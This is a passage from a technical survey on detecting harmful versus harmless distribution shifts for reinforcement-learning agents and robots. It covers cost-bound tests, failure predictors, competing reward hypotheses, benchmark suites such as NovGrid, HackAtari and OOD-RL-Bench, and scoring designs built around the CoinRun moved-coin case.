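Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, count a change as out-of-distribution only if it raises the policy's expected cost. Each whole episode has a cost between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, the cost might be 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one, and the robot can often check whether the grasp succeeded with its own camera or force sensor.

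They first prove a limit on the expected cost in training, using a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. The designer chooses a distribution $P_0$ over the network's weights before using the training environments. Training turns it into a new distribution $P$, and the designer draws one policy $\pi$ from $P$ for deployment. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) \le C_S(\pi) + B, \qquad B^2 = \frac{1}{2m}\left(\ln\frac{16\sqrt{m}}{\delta^3} + D_2(P \,\|\, P_0)\right)$$

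Here $C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi)$ is the expected cost over all environments of the kind used in training, $C_S(\pi)$ is the average cost in the $m$ training environments, and $B$ is a positive margin. The Rényi divergence $D_2$ measures how far training moved the distribution of weights. The limit is therefore tight when there are many training environments and training changes the weight distribution only slightly.

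After deployment, the robot runs in $n$ new environments. Let $\tau$ be the amount by which its average cost there exceeds the limit. If the expected cost has not risen and the limit holds, the probability of an average this high is at most

$$e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

and the detector raises an alarm when this number is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

The grasping experiment used 500 training mugs and a $\delta$ of 0.01. The formula gives a limit of at least 0.14, so the 0.1 that Farid and colleagues report was presumably rounded down. With a limit of 0.14, two failed grasps in a row give 0.052, just above the alarm level, and three give 0.012.

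A second test subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta')/(2n)}$ from the average cost and raises an alarm if the result still exceeds the limit. Its false-alarm rate is at most $\delta + \delta'$. A mirror-image test uses a lower limit on training cost and can support the conclusion that the cost has not risen. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

Farid and colleagues also guarantee a maximum false-negative rate, but it counts only cases where the detector wrongly reports that the cost has not risen. A detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy the guarantee without ever detecting a change. The guarantees also apply only when the number of environments is fixed in advance. An operator who checks after every grasp and stops at the first alarm is running several tests, so the real false-alarm rate can exceed the guaranteed one. Farid and colleagues leave this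 online setting for future work. BFAR's approach to repeated tests could be adapted to it, though BFAR's false-alarm control is estimated from recordings, not proven.

PAC-Bayes requires a special training procedure, so it is awkward to apply to an existing agent. A designer with spare environments, meaning ones not used in training, could use a simpler limit that follows from Hoeffding's inequality, the result behind the exponential formula above. For any fixed policy, the expected cost is at most the average cost on $m$ spare environments plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, again with probability $1-\delta$. For 500 spare environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the added term is 0.07, half the 0.14 above. PAC-Bayes has the advantage that it can use the same environments for training and for calculating the limit.

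### Harmful and harmless changes in robot tests

In the grasping experiments, the change was often in the position of the object the robot had to reach. A policy learned to pick up mugs placed at random in a square 10 cm wide. The experimenters then widened the square in steps and gave the robot ten mugs at each size. On a real arm, failures became more frequent as the square grew, and both tests raised an alarm at 50 cm. In simulation, both raised it at 40 cm. When bowls replaced the mugs, the alarm came after three attempts on the real arm and four in simulation.

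This resembles a moved goal more closely than changes in gravity or friction do, and the alarm depended on whether the robot could still do its task. But the arm failed because it could not handle the new positions, whereas the CoinRun agent skilfully carries out a different task. This difference should not matter to a detector that measures only outcomes.

The second set of experiments used a small drone that had to avoid obstacles. It received a depth image and chose one of several recorded manoeuvres. The cost was

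$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_{\min}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is a distance that counts as safe. With a safe distance of 500 mm, passing within 250 mm costs 0.5.

Farid and colleagues compared the cost-based tests with two scores computed from the policy's output, the highest probability and the highest logit. In one simulated test, they reduced the number of obstacles from nine to four and placed them at random, which lowered the expected cost by only 0.02. The highest probability flagged 100 per cent of the test sets and the highest logit flagged 98.6 per cent, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1 per cent. When the change made the task harder, all the detectors responded, although the output scores detected small rises in cost more often.

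This is strong evidence that output scores can react to changes that do no damage. It is weaker evidence of how well the cost-based tests find harmful changes. With ten flights in each test set ($n = 10$), the average cost has to exceed the limit by 0.39 before the first test raises an alarm, so that test will rarely detect mild changes. When the experimenters flew the real drone ten times through narrower gaps, the tests did not reach the 95 per cent confidence needed for an alarm.

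Regret can also change when the policy's cost does not. With only four obstacles, a better policy might keep much further away from them. If so, the best achievable cost fell while the drone's cost stayed the same, and the drone's regret, which is the gap between the two, grew. Farid and colleagues call this change task-irrelevant because they compare the policy with its own past performance.

Wind was a good test of the opposite case, a change that the depth image does not show. With a fan blowing at up to about 5 m/s, the drone flew closer to obstacles, and the tests raised an alarm when the fan was at full speed. A score that depends only on the policy's output for the depth image could not have detected the wind.

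In their conclusion, Farid and colleagues acknowledge that the robot has to incur costs, and perhaps fail, before the alarm is raised. They suggest using predicted costs instead, but what the model has learned about the task limits how accurate those predictions can be. The CoinRun critic, for example, would predict success for an agent heading for the end wall, wherever the coin was.

### Predicting failure from past successes and failures

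More recent work on robots uses learned models to predict failure during the episode. Much of it concerns vision-language-action (VLA) policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that uses a VLA's internal features to estimate the likelihood that the task will fail. The detector is trained on recordings of both successful and failed episodes.

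The threshold comes from functional conformal prediction and varies over the course of an episode. For example, it might be set so that 95 per cent of successful episodes stay below it throughout. On tasks the detector was not trained on, SAFE detected failures better than the methods it was compared with, and it had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed. The paper's explanation is that a VLA's features contain general information about success and failure that is similar across tasks.

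A detector trained on outcomes can learn to ignore harmless novelty. If a robot succeeds in front of an unfamiliar background, the recording counts as a success and training lowers the detector's score for it. Deep SVDD trains only on familiar inputs, so it can't learn which unfamiliar ones turned out well. However, training on outcomes requires examples of failure, which somebody has to collect in simulation or on a real robot.

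This approach might not carry over to an agent like CoinRun's. A VLA follows many different instructions, so its features need to represent the current goal. The CoinRun agent had one goal, always in the same direction, so its later layers may contain little about the coin. A failure detector that used those layers would have trouble with displaced coins even if it was trained on them, unless some other feature, such as a ledge, predicted failure.

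According to *SAFECAST* (2026), failure detectors like SAFE can warn late or not at all when the images or instructions differ from those used for calibration. SAFECAST adds contrast sets, with altered images, altered instructions or both, to training and calibration. It detected failures more reliably than SAFE under such changes, and altering images and instructions together helped more than altering either alone. A version trained in simulation and calibrated on a physical robot outperformed more expensive training on real-world data.

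Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, requires successful episodes and a description of the task, but no recorded failures. One part checks whether the short action sequences that the policy plans at successive moments are consistent with each other, since erratic plans can lead to problems such as collisions. But a robot can act consistently and still make no progress, so the other part uses a vision-language model to assess progress on the task from video of the robot.

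The CoinRun agent would probably pass the first check, since it runs steadily to the right. The second check could catch it, because a description such as "collect the coin" rules out "reach the right end" as the goal. The check would still have to flag the problem before the agent passed the coin. Running Sentinel's second part on the moved-coin levels, with and without new backgrounds, would directly test whether a task description makes a detector selective.

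### Keeping two hypotheses about the reward

A detector could keep several reward functions that fit the training data and raise an alarm when the best action differs between them, without waiting for a failure. In the closest experiment, on CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI.

The ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right, and learned which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly to the right, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. This gave about 2,500 steps of data without reward labels. From both sets of data, ACE produced two reward hypotheses, one that rewarded reaching the right end and one that rewarded getting the coin.

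A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two hypothetical rewards. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps on levels with random coins, using that hypothesis as its reward. Each agent was scored on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
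| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

With 50,000 levels, chance differences between levels could explain only a few tenths of a percentage point. Differences between training runs could be larger, but Armstrong and colleagues give only one figure for each agent. They show the ACE agent turning back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stays stuck at the wall. This supports their claim that the ACE agent learned the intended goal, although it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Because the algorithm is secret, other researchers cannot check how it produced two convenient hypotheses.

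Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses no new reward information, but the person's choice is information about the task. Choosing between the goals requires some such information because the training data fit both equally well. The prudent agent doesn't need it because it pursues both goals, which works in CoinRun because an agent can usually collect the coin on the way to the wall. In a task where reaching one goal meant giving up the other, averaging over the two goals would not produce this compromise.

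ACE is more a training method than a detector. It produces a new policy but does not signal a change, and the experiment did not measure false alarms on unchanged levels. Most importantly, ACE needs data from the changed levels, so someone must already know or suspect that something has changed.

### Turning disagreement into an alarm

A detector based on the same idea would keep the reward hypotheses it had before the change. For each new situation, it would estimate the trained policy's regret under every hypothesis and raise an alarm if the regret was high under one and low under another. Unlike a reward monitor, it could do this from the first image, before the agent made a mistake. It would also need a way to predict where the policy would take the agent, such as a simulator or a world model.

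Competing hypotheses are hard to find. Several reward networks trained on the ordinary levels might all reward reaching the right-hand end of the level, just as several critics might all value it. Armstrong and colleagues mention DivDis, an existing method for image classifiers that deliberately trains different solutions. It uses one network with several heads and penalises them when one head's prediction on unlabelled data gives information about another's. If the unlabelled images show coins away from the wall, the penalty pushes one head towards the coin and another towards the wall.

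But the penalty would also make the heads disagree about harmless changes. Given unlabelled levels that differ only in their background, for example, one head might learn to predict a reward only in front of familiar scenery. Disagreement would then show only that the training data don't settle whether a feature affects reward, which is true of nearly every new feature.

A person could resolve many of these questions in a few seconds by choosing between two pictures, and would not choose a reward that depends on the scenery. A designer could also write the hypotheses by hand, listing the features that always accompanied the reward in training. For CoinRun, the list might include the coin, the end wall and the distance travelled. This limits the alarms to differences the designer considers plausible, but misses any feature left off the list.

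### What each detector needs and when it can respond

The detector families need different information after deployment, and this largely determines how early they can respond. The last column of the table gives the earliest possible alarm in the seven-cell corridor when the goal visibly moves from cell 7 to cell 1.

| Basis of the score | Needed after deployment | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of value estimates | Several critics or heads | First image, if they disagree about the new position |
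| Errors in predicted transitions | Observations and usually actions | First step, if the model mispredicts the goal; otherwise fourth step |
| Surprise in a world model (KL test) | Images, actions and the world model | Second image |
| Policy outputs or features | The policy network | First image, if they depend on the goal |
| Reward at each step | A reward signal | Third step |
| Cost compared with a limit | A measure of success for each episode | After about three failed episodes |
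| Learned failure predictor | Policy features, after training on outcomes | During the first episode, if similar failures were in the training data |
| Competing reward hypotheses | Images, the hypotheses and a forecast of the policy's path | First image |

Most of the early alarms depend on what the agent has learned about the goal, so they may not work for an agent that has learned only to go right. The reward and cost detectors respond later but do not depend on this.

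The next table compares three detectors on several corridor changes. The first compares each reward with its value in training. The second uses a cost of 1 for failing to reach the goal and 0 otherwise. The third uses the hypotheses "reach the goal" and "reach the right end".

| Change | Regret | Reward at each step | Success or failure | Two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls recoloured | 0 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
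| Goal visibly moved to cell 1 | 27 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Invisible goal moved to cell 1 | 27 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Goal payment halved | 0 | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Goal visibly moved to cell 6 | 0 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Second goal, worth 30, added in cell 1 | 20 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Measuring success instead of reward avoids a false alarm when the reward for reaching the goal halves, because the agent still reaches it. The two hypotheses give the earliest warning of the visible move but cannot detect the invisible one, because the images don't show it. A designer could therefore use the hypotheses for early warnings and a record of successes to detect changes that don't appear in the images.

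None of the three responds to the second goal, because the agent still succeeds at its old task and neither hypothesis includes the new object's higher value. The agent or a backup controller would have to go left to discover that doing so now gives more reward.

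## Choosing test environments and procedurally generated levels

The corridor is a convenient test because the tester can change one thing and calculate exactly how much reward the agent loses as a result. Testers have less control in larger environments. Many published test suites include no changes to the goal's location, and few include changes chosen to be harmless. Anyone relying on a benchmark score therefore needs to know what was changed and how it affected the agent.

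### One change at a known time

A typical test starts with a trained policy that no longer learns. The tester records it in the unchanged environment, fits the detector to some of the recordings and uses others to set the alarm threshold. The tester then runs the same policy with one thing changed and notes the step at which the change began.

As in the ACTI tests, the tester should compare later scores with those from an unchanged twin episode. Mittag and colleagues' OOD-RL-Bench includes a detector that measures how quickly similar stretches of an episode diverge. On unchanged episodes, it separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. For steps after a fault, its average AUROC was 0.901 when they were compared with earlier steps of the same episode, but 0.539 when they were compared with the same steps of an unchanged twin.

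The wrong comparison can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of a detector. In a pilot for the later study of ACTI, Mittag and colleagues used one policy and no twin episodes, and adding the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. When they used twin episodes and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010.

Deciding when a moved goal begins to count as a change is harder. Suppose a tester moves the coin in CoinRun before the level starts, the coin comes into view at step 60, and the agent runs past it at step 75. An alarm at step 70 comes 70 steps after the level starts, 10 steps after the first evidence of the change, and 5 steps before the mistake. If the tester records when the level started, when the coin came into view, and when the agent ran past it, they can tell a slow detector from one that had no evidence yet.

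Some testers alter stored recordings instead, as in most of the ACTI tests. This takes few resources and gives every detector identical data, but the alteration cannot reduce the agent's reward. Testers need a live run to find out whether the agent still reaches a moved goal.

### New levels and altered generators

In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a random seed and a fixed set of rules. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of games built this way. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point out that Procgen varies the design of its levels and the look of its backgrounds and objects, whereas the standard Atari games offer no variations. They also cite CoinRun as a sign that such variety may not be enough, since agents trained on it still learned the wrong goal.

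A tester can draw three groups of levels from a generator like CoinRun's. The first contains the levels used in training. The second uses new seeds with the same rules, so the layouts are new but the coin is still at the far right. Only the third differs from the training distribution, because the tester changes a rule, for example by letting the coin appear anywhere.

The unchanged half of a test should consist of new levels from the original generator, not the training levels. Suppose a detector has memorised the training levels and raises an alarm on any level it has not seen. It separates training levels from levels with a moved coin perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC is only 0.5 when the ordinary levels are also new. In use, nearly every level is new. If one new level in a hundred has a moved coin, 99 of every 100 alarms come from ordinary levels, and an agent with broad training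 completes about 99 per cent of those.

### Isolating a moved coin

Even with the right comparison group, differences between levels can hide the effect of the coin. Suppose a detector's score varies between levels with a standard deviation of 10, because some backgrounds and layouts are harder for it than others. Repeated plays of one level add noise with a standard deviation of 1, and moving the coin adds 2 points. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC for moved coins on unrelated levels is

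$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2(10^2+1^2)}}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detector seems almost blind to the coin.

The tester can instead build each level twice from the same seed and move the coin in one copy. The effects of background and layout then cancel when the two scores are compared. The copy with the moved coin scores higher with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 92 per cent, which shows that the detector responds to the coin. But an operator has no second copy of the level to compare with, so 0.56 still predicts performance in use.

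Matched copies of a level can fail to match if the generator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, because an extra draw for the coin's position can shift every later draw and produce a different level from the same seed. The tester should choose the coin's new position last or use a separate random sequence for it. Adding a new background to each copy gives four versions of every level: unchanged, new background only, moved coin only, and both. Comparing them separates the effect of moving the coin from the effect of changing the background.

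The tester also has to run the agent in each version of a level before labelling the change as reward-relevant or not. In tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard agent collected 59 per cent of randomly placed coins, mostly because they lay in its path. It lost little or no reward in those levels, so labelling every moved coin as reward-relevant would be wrong more often than right.

### Altered physics and corrupted images

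In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) modified three simple environments. In CartPole, they varied gravity, the cart's mass, the pole's mass and length, and the strength of the push from a tenth to ten times their normal values. In Pendulum, they varied five physical quantities from a twentieth to twenty times normal. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images with motion blur, coarse pixels or one of two kinds of noise.

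They ran a trained agent in all these versions and kept only those where it failed. They then tested three measures of uncertainty: dropout, an ensemble of networks, and DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of whole neurons.

The main tables report the best of several trials, which makes the results look better than they are. With gravity eight times normal in CartPole, DropConnect's best AUROC was 0.992, but its five trials averaged 0.824 and the lowest was 0.693. With a pole four times the normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993 and its average was 0.883. In Pendulum, the averages for all three methods were between about 0.57 and 0.68. Stronger corruption was sometimes harder to detect. The ensemble's best AUROC for motion blur in Pong fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as the blur increased.

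Keeping only the versions where the agent failed ensures that every change in the test hurt its performance, but it leaves no harmless changes for comparison. The CartPole versions that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro set aside could provide them. If an agent keeps the pole up for a whole episode, it earns the highest possible return and has zero regret, so that version is a nuisance change. The failures would need a further check, because perhaps no policy can balance the pole at extreme settings. Training a new agent on each failed version could show which failures were avoidable.

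### NovGrid and the length of the best solution

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, extended MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava, so that the rules change at a chosen episode. They supply eleven example changes and sort them partly by their effect on the best solutions:

- A barrier makes the best solutions longer, as when a door starts to need two keys.
- A shortcut makes them shorter, as when a locked door becomes unlocked.
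- A delta leaves them the same, which must refer to their length, since the example is a door that needs a different key.

One of the eleven, GoalLocationChange, moves the goal, and they class it as a delta. They deliberately leave out changes to the reward.

These classes are based on the task and not on the trained policy, so they can't be used as labels for reward relevance. In the corridor, where the agent starts in cell 4 and always goes right, every class includes both harmful and harmless changes.

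| Change to the corridor | Steps in the best solution | Class | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls recoloured | 3, as before | Delta | 0 |
| Goal moved to cell 1 | 3, as before | Delta | 27 |
| Goal moved to cell 6 | 2 | Shortcut | 0 |
| Second goal of equal value added in cell 3 | 1 | Shortcut | 2 |
| Corridor extended to the right, goal in new cell 8 | 4 | Barrier | 0 |
| Corridor extended to the left, goal in new cell 0 | 4 | Barrier | 26 |

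NovGrid's measures assess how agents adapt, and Balloch and colleagues leave measures of detection to future work. But one of their experiments can be used to estimate regret. They trained an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with two keys and one door, then changed which key opened the door. Before any further training, the agent scored 0.0531, while a random agent always scored zero. After about 300,000 more training steps, its score levelled off at about 0.8. Since a policy scoring about 0.8 was possible, the original policy's regret after the change was at least about 0.75.

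A detector cannot always find such a change in the first image. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which describes NovGrid further, gives the swapped key and lava that becomes safe as examples of changes an agent has to experience before it can notice them. An agent that has learned to avoid lava may never notice that it has become safe, even if crossing it is now the quickest route. *NovelGridworlds*, a similar framework, has four tasks with twelve changes each and is meant for testing both detection and adaptation.

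### Altered Atari games

HackAtari provides 50 variations of 16 Atari games. The games' source code is not openly available, so Delfosse and colleagues overwrite values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten memory cells to zero turns all the cars black.

The results include scores for agents trained on the changed game, so readers can estimate how much a better policy could have earned. The agents used proximal policy optimization. The human players had practised only the original games.

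| Change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | Human players, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 6,149 |
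| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 12,200 |

With black cars, the agent scored about 8 points lower than an agent trained on them. The traffic had not changed, and the human players' scores did not fall. A colour change can therefore affect reward for a network that has learned to rely on colour, so a tester shouldn't label it harmless without running the agent. If Zollicoffer and colleagues' agent had the same weakness, their detector's alarms for black cars were justified.

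The Kangaroo result shows the opposite danger. An agent trained on the changed game also scored zero, so comparing the two agents would suggest that the original had lost nothing, even though the human scores show that far better play was possible.

HackAtari also lets users replace the reward function. In Seaquest, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing divers, which the original game does not reward. They used such changes to train new behaviour. If the reward function changed after a policy had finished training, only a detector that receives rewards could detect the change. The listed variation closest to a moved goal may be one in Montezuma's Revenge that changes which item lies in which room.

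### Nine faults in LunarLander

Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 specifically for comparing detectors. Their demonstration uses one trained LunarLander policy with an average return of about 230. They fitted eight detectors to 30 unchanged episodes, then tested them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166.

Five of the faults were added to stored recordings, and the other four were added while the policy was running. For each fault, the table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the share of unchanged steps that detector would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95 per cent of changed steps.

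| Fault | Applied to | Best detector | AUROC | Unchanged steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Recording | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0% |
| Sudden shift in average and spread | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% |
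| Readings arrive several steps late | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% |
| Engine command sticks | Live run | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% |
| All movements larger than normal | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% |
| Movements larger only when the main engine fires | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% |
| Movements grow gradually larger | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. The main-engine fault is hard to detect because most of the flight may look normal. Detection also depends on the strength of the fault. PEDM's AUROC for larger movements was 0.608 when each movement was 15 per cent larger than normal, and 0.927, the figure in the table, when each was 2.2 times its normal size.

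The next table averages each detector's results over all nine faults. If a detector raised no alarm after the fault began, its delay counts as 334 steps, the rest of the episode.

| Detector | What raises the score | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in the predicted next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | Unusual averages, trends or variation over recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
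| Kernel density | Values that were rare in the recordings | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among predicted next states | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average, adjusted for normal variation | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar stretches of an episode drifting apart quickly | 0.539 | 261.6 |
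| CUSUM | Accumulated departures from normal | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC but also the longest average delay. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from a set of unchanged episodes, so its scores could be clearly above normal without setting off an alarm. For the uniformly larger movements, PEDM had an average delay of 297 steps, while the window statistics had a delay of 27 steps and an AUROC of 0.899. Someone who compared detectors only by AUROC might therefore choose one that rarely raises an alarm in time.

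None of the nine faults moves the landing pad or alters the reward. The five faults in the recordings could not affect the policy, and the published tables give no returns for the other four. The scores therefore measure how well each detector finds faults in sensors, engines and physics, in one game and with one policy. The ACTI study used six environments and set the strength of each fault without looking at the detectors' scores, but it tested only the same kinds of fault.

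The software would let a tester add a moved landing pad. However, the policy receives eight numbers describing the lander's position, speed, tilt and leg contacts, with no separate entry for the pad. Unless the tester adds the pad's coordinates or adjusts the lander's reported position to match, the move would be invisible to the policy, like the goal in the corridor.

### Which tests separate harmful from harmless changes

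A change can be harmful even when the task stays the same. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot inserted a USB plug among new objects and with its cable arranged differently. The task and the definition of safety stayed the same, but the distance between the new observations and the training data rose from about 1.2 to more than 8.5. A new object on the table may not affect the robot's best movements, but a cable in the way probably does. Testing the two changes separately would show whether the distance distinguishes them.

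For each of the main test suites and experiments covered so far, the table shows whether the trained policy's actions stop being the best ones and whether the test labels harmful and harmless changes separately.

| Test | What changes | Does the best action change? | Separate labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Sensors and physics | Not measured, though average return fell | No |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Mainly the correlation of noise over time | Not measured | No |
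| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | Physics and image quality | The agent fails, perhaps unavoidably in some versions | No, only failures kept |
| OOD-RL-Bench | Sensors, engines and physics | Not in edited recordings; not measured in live runs | No |
| NovGrid | Objects, rules and the goal's position | Depends on the policy | No, classes use solution length |
| HackAtari | Colours, rules, layouts and rewards | Often, judging by scores after retraining | No, classes use the kind of change |
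| YRC-Bench | Mostly harder levels and new objects | Not measured separately | No |
| FakeGoal | The goal stops working | Not if there is no other goal | No harmless change included |
| Moved-coin levels | The coin's position | Yes, where the agent would miss the coin | No, though the agent still gets the coin in many levels |
| Boult and colleagues, CartPole | Physics | In some settings | Regret measured, but no alarms tested |
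| Farid and colleagues | Object positions, obstacles and wind | Not measured | Yes, by the policy's cost |
| Cheese mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* | The cheese's position | Yes, if the agent heads for the corner instead | Yes, but no detector tested |

Other collections of test environments could supply more changes. According to Wibowo and colleagues, Robust-Gymnasium disturbs observations, rewards, actions and the environment itself, while RL-ViGen varies features such as lighting, camera views and the robot's body. Both measure how well agents cope with changes, so someone testing a detector would still have to measure regret and label each change.

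The cheese mazes are the easiest of these tests to adapt for moved goals. The study uses one generator that always puts the cheese in the top left corner and another that can put it anywhere in the maze. In additional experiments, the second generator limits the cheese to a square region around that corner, with sides ranging from 1 cell to 13 cells (the whole maze). A tester could gradually widen the region to see how far the cheese has to move before a detector responds. Some cheese would still land in the corner by chance, so the tester would need to label each maze individually. Repainting the walls in copies of the same mazes would add harmless changes, which the original study did not need.

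## Scoring whether a detector prefers reward-relevant changes

After labelling each changed level as harmful or harmless, a tester still has to turn the detector's alarms into a score. The usual score, AUROC against unchanged episodes, cannot measure whether the detector responds more strongly to harmful changes than to harmless ones, even if the tester chose the changes well.

### What AUROC against unchanged episodes leaves out

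If a share $w$ of the changed episodes are reward-relevant, AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{rel}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{nui}}$$

Here $A_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability that a reward-relevant episode scores higher than an unchanged one, and $A_{\text{nui}}$ is the same probability for a nuisance episode. With equal numbers of reward-relevant and nuisance episodes, a detector with $A_{\text{rel}} = 0.95$ and $A_{\text{nui}} = 0.65$ has an AUROC of 0.80. A detector with the two values swapped has the same AUROC, although it responds more readily to nuisance changes than to reward-relevant ones.

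Reporting the two values separately helps, but not when both are near 1. Suppose unchanged episodes score between 0 and 1, nuisance episodes score 5 and reward-relevant episodes score 10. Both values are 1, and a threshold of 7 would flag only the reward-relevant episodes. If the nuisance and reward-relevant scores were swapped, both values would still be 1, but any threshold that flagged the reward-relevant episodes would also flag the nuisance ones.

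A direct measure of the detector's preference is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen reward-relevant episode higher than a randomly chosen nuisance episode. The probability is 1 if every reward-relevant episode scores higher than every nuisance episode, 0 if every one scores lower, and 0.5 if the detector has no preference. This measure leaves out unchanged episodes, so the tester also needs the false-positive rate on those.

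### A four-cell design

The direct measure can mislead if the harmful changes are also the most visible, because a detector that responds only to the number of altered pixels would appear to prefer harmful changes. To prevent this, a tester can vary the size of the visible change independently of its effect on the best action. The design below is a proposal, not an established benchmark.

| | Agent's actions still best | Agent's actions no longer best |
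|---|---|---|
| Small visible change | Coin moved to a spot on the agent's usual path | Coin moved to a spot the agent runs past |
| Large visible change | New background, coin on the agent's path | New background, coin where the agent runs past it |

The two changes in each row look about equally large and differ mainly in whether the agent gets the coin. Ordinary moved-coin levels already fill both cells of the top row, because a standard agent collects many displaced coins by accident. If a new background makes the agent fail, the level belongs in the right column even if the coin is on the agent's path.

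Coins the agent misses may lie on ledges more often than coins it collects. A detector that responded to ledges would then appear selective, so each cell should contain a similar mix of terrain.

For images, the tester can measure a change's visible size as the share of pixels that differ between two copies of a level with the character in the same place. The harmless changes must be visible too. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) describes a second cart in CartPole that the agent cannot observe and that never affects the first. No detector could respond to a change in that cart, so including such changes would make every detector look better at ignoring harmless ones.

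The next table gives invented alarm rates for two detectors.

| Detector | Small, harmless | Small, harmful | Large, harmless | Large, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to size | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Responds to size and harm | 10% | 60% | 30% | 80% |

The average difference within rows is 0 percentage points for the first detector and 50 for the second. If a tester compared only small harmful changes, such as moved coins, with large harmless ones, such as new backgrounds, the first detector would seem better at detecting harmless changes, at 90 per cent against 20 per cent for harmful ones. Comparing large harmful changes with small harmless ones would make the same detector seem highly selective for harmful changes.

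### Published designs that come close

Boult and colleagues' framework also separates dissimilarity from regret. Their CartPole experiment measured both but did not test any alarms. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) applies the framework to a classifier that recognises human activities. If someone knocks the camera over, the image rotates but the correct labels stay the same, so a classifier that keeps reporting new activities is reacting to a large, harmless change. The same rotation could be harmful for a robot that steers by its camera.

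The closest experiment is the simulated drone test by Farid and colleagues. They generated 2,000 test sets of ten environments at each level of difficulty, estimated the policy's expected cost at each level, and plotted the share of sets flagged against the change in cost. Detectors based on the highest probability or the highest logit flagged many sets that were easier than training, and exceeded the intended 5 per cent false-alarm rate on new environments from the training distribution. But the number of obstacles and the gaps between them affected both the image and the cost. To vary these separately, a four-cell version would need pairs of layouts that altered the depth image equally but differed in regret.

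NovGrid also uses a crossed design. Balloch and colleagues sort changes by solution length, by whether they affect objects or actions, and by whether they affect one property or a relation. Their examples cover all twelve combinations, but they don't sort changes by visible size.

### How many alarms concern a reward-relevant change

Even a selective detector can produce mostly unimportant alarms, because harmless changes may greatly outnumber harmful ones in use. Suppose 5 per cent of changes are reward-relevant and the rest are nuisance changes. Detector A flags 90 per cent of both kinds, while Detector B flags 70 per cent of reward-relevant changes and 20 per cent of nuisance changes. The table shows the results for 1,000 changed episodes.

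| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for the 50 reward-relevant changes | 45 | 35 |
| Alarms for the 950 nuisance changes | 855 | 190 |
| Share of all changes flagged | 90% | 22.5% |
| Share of alarms that concern a reward-relevant change | 5% | 15.6% |

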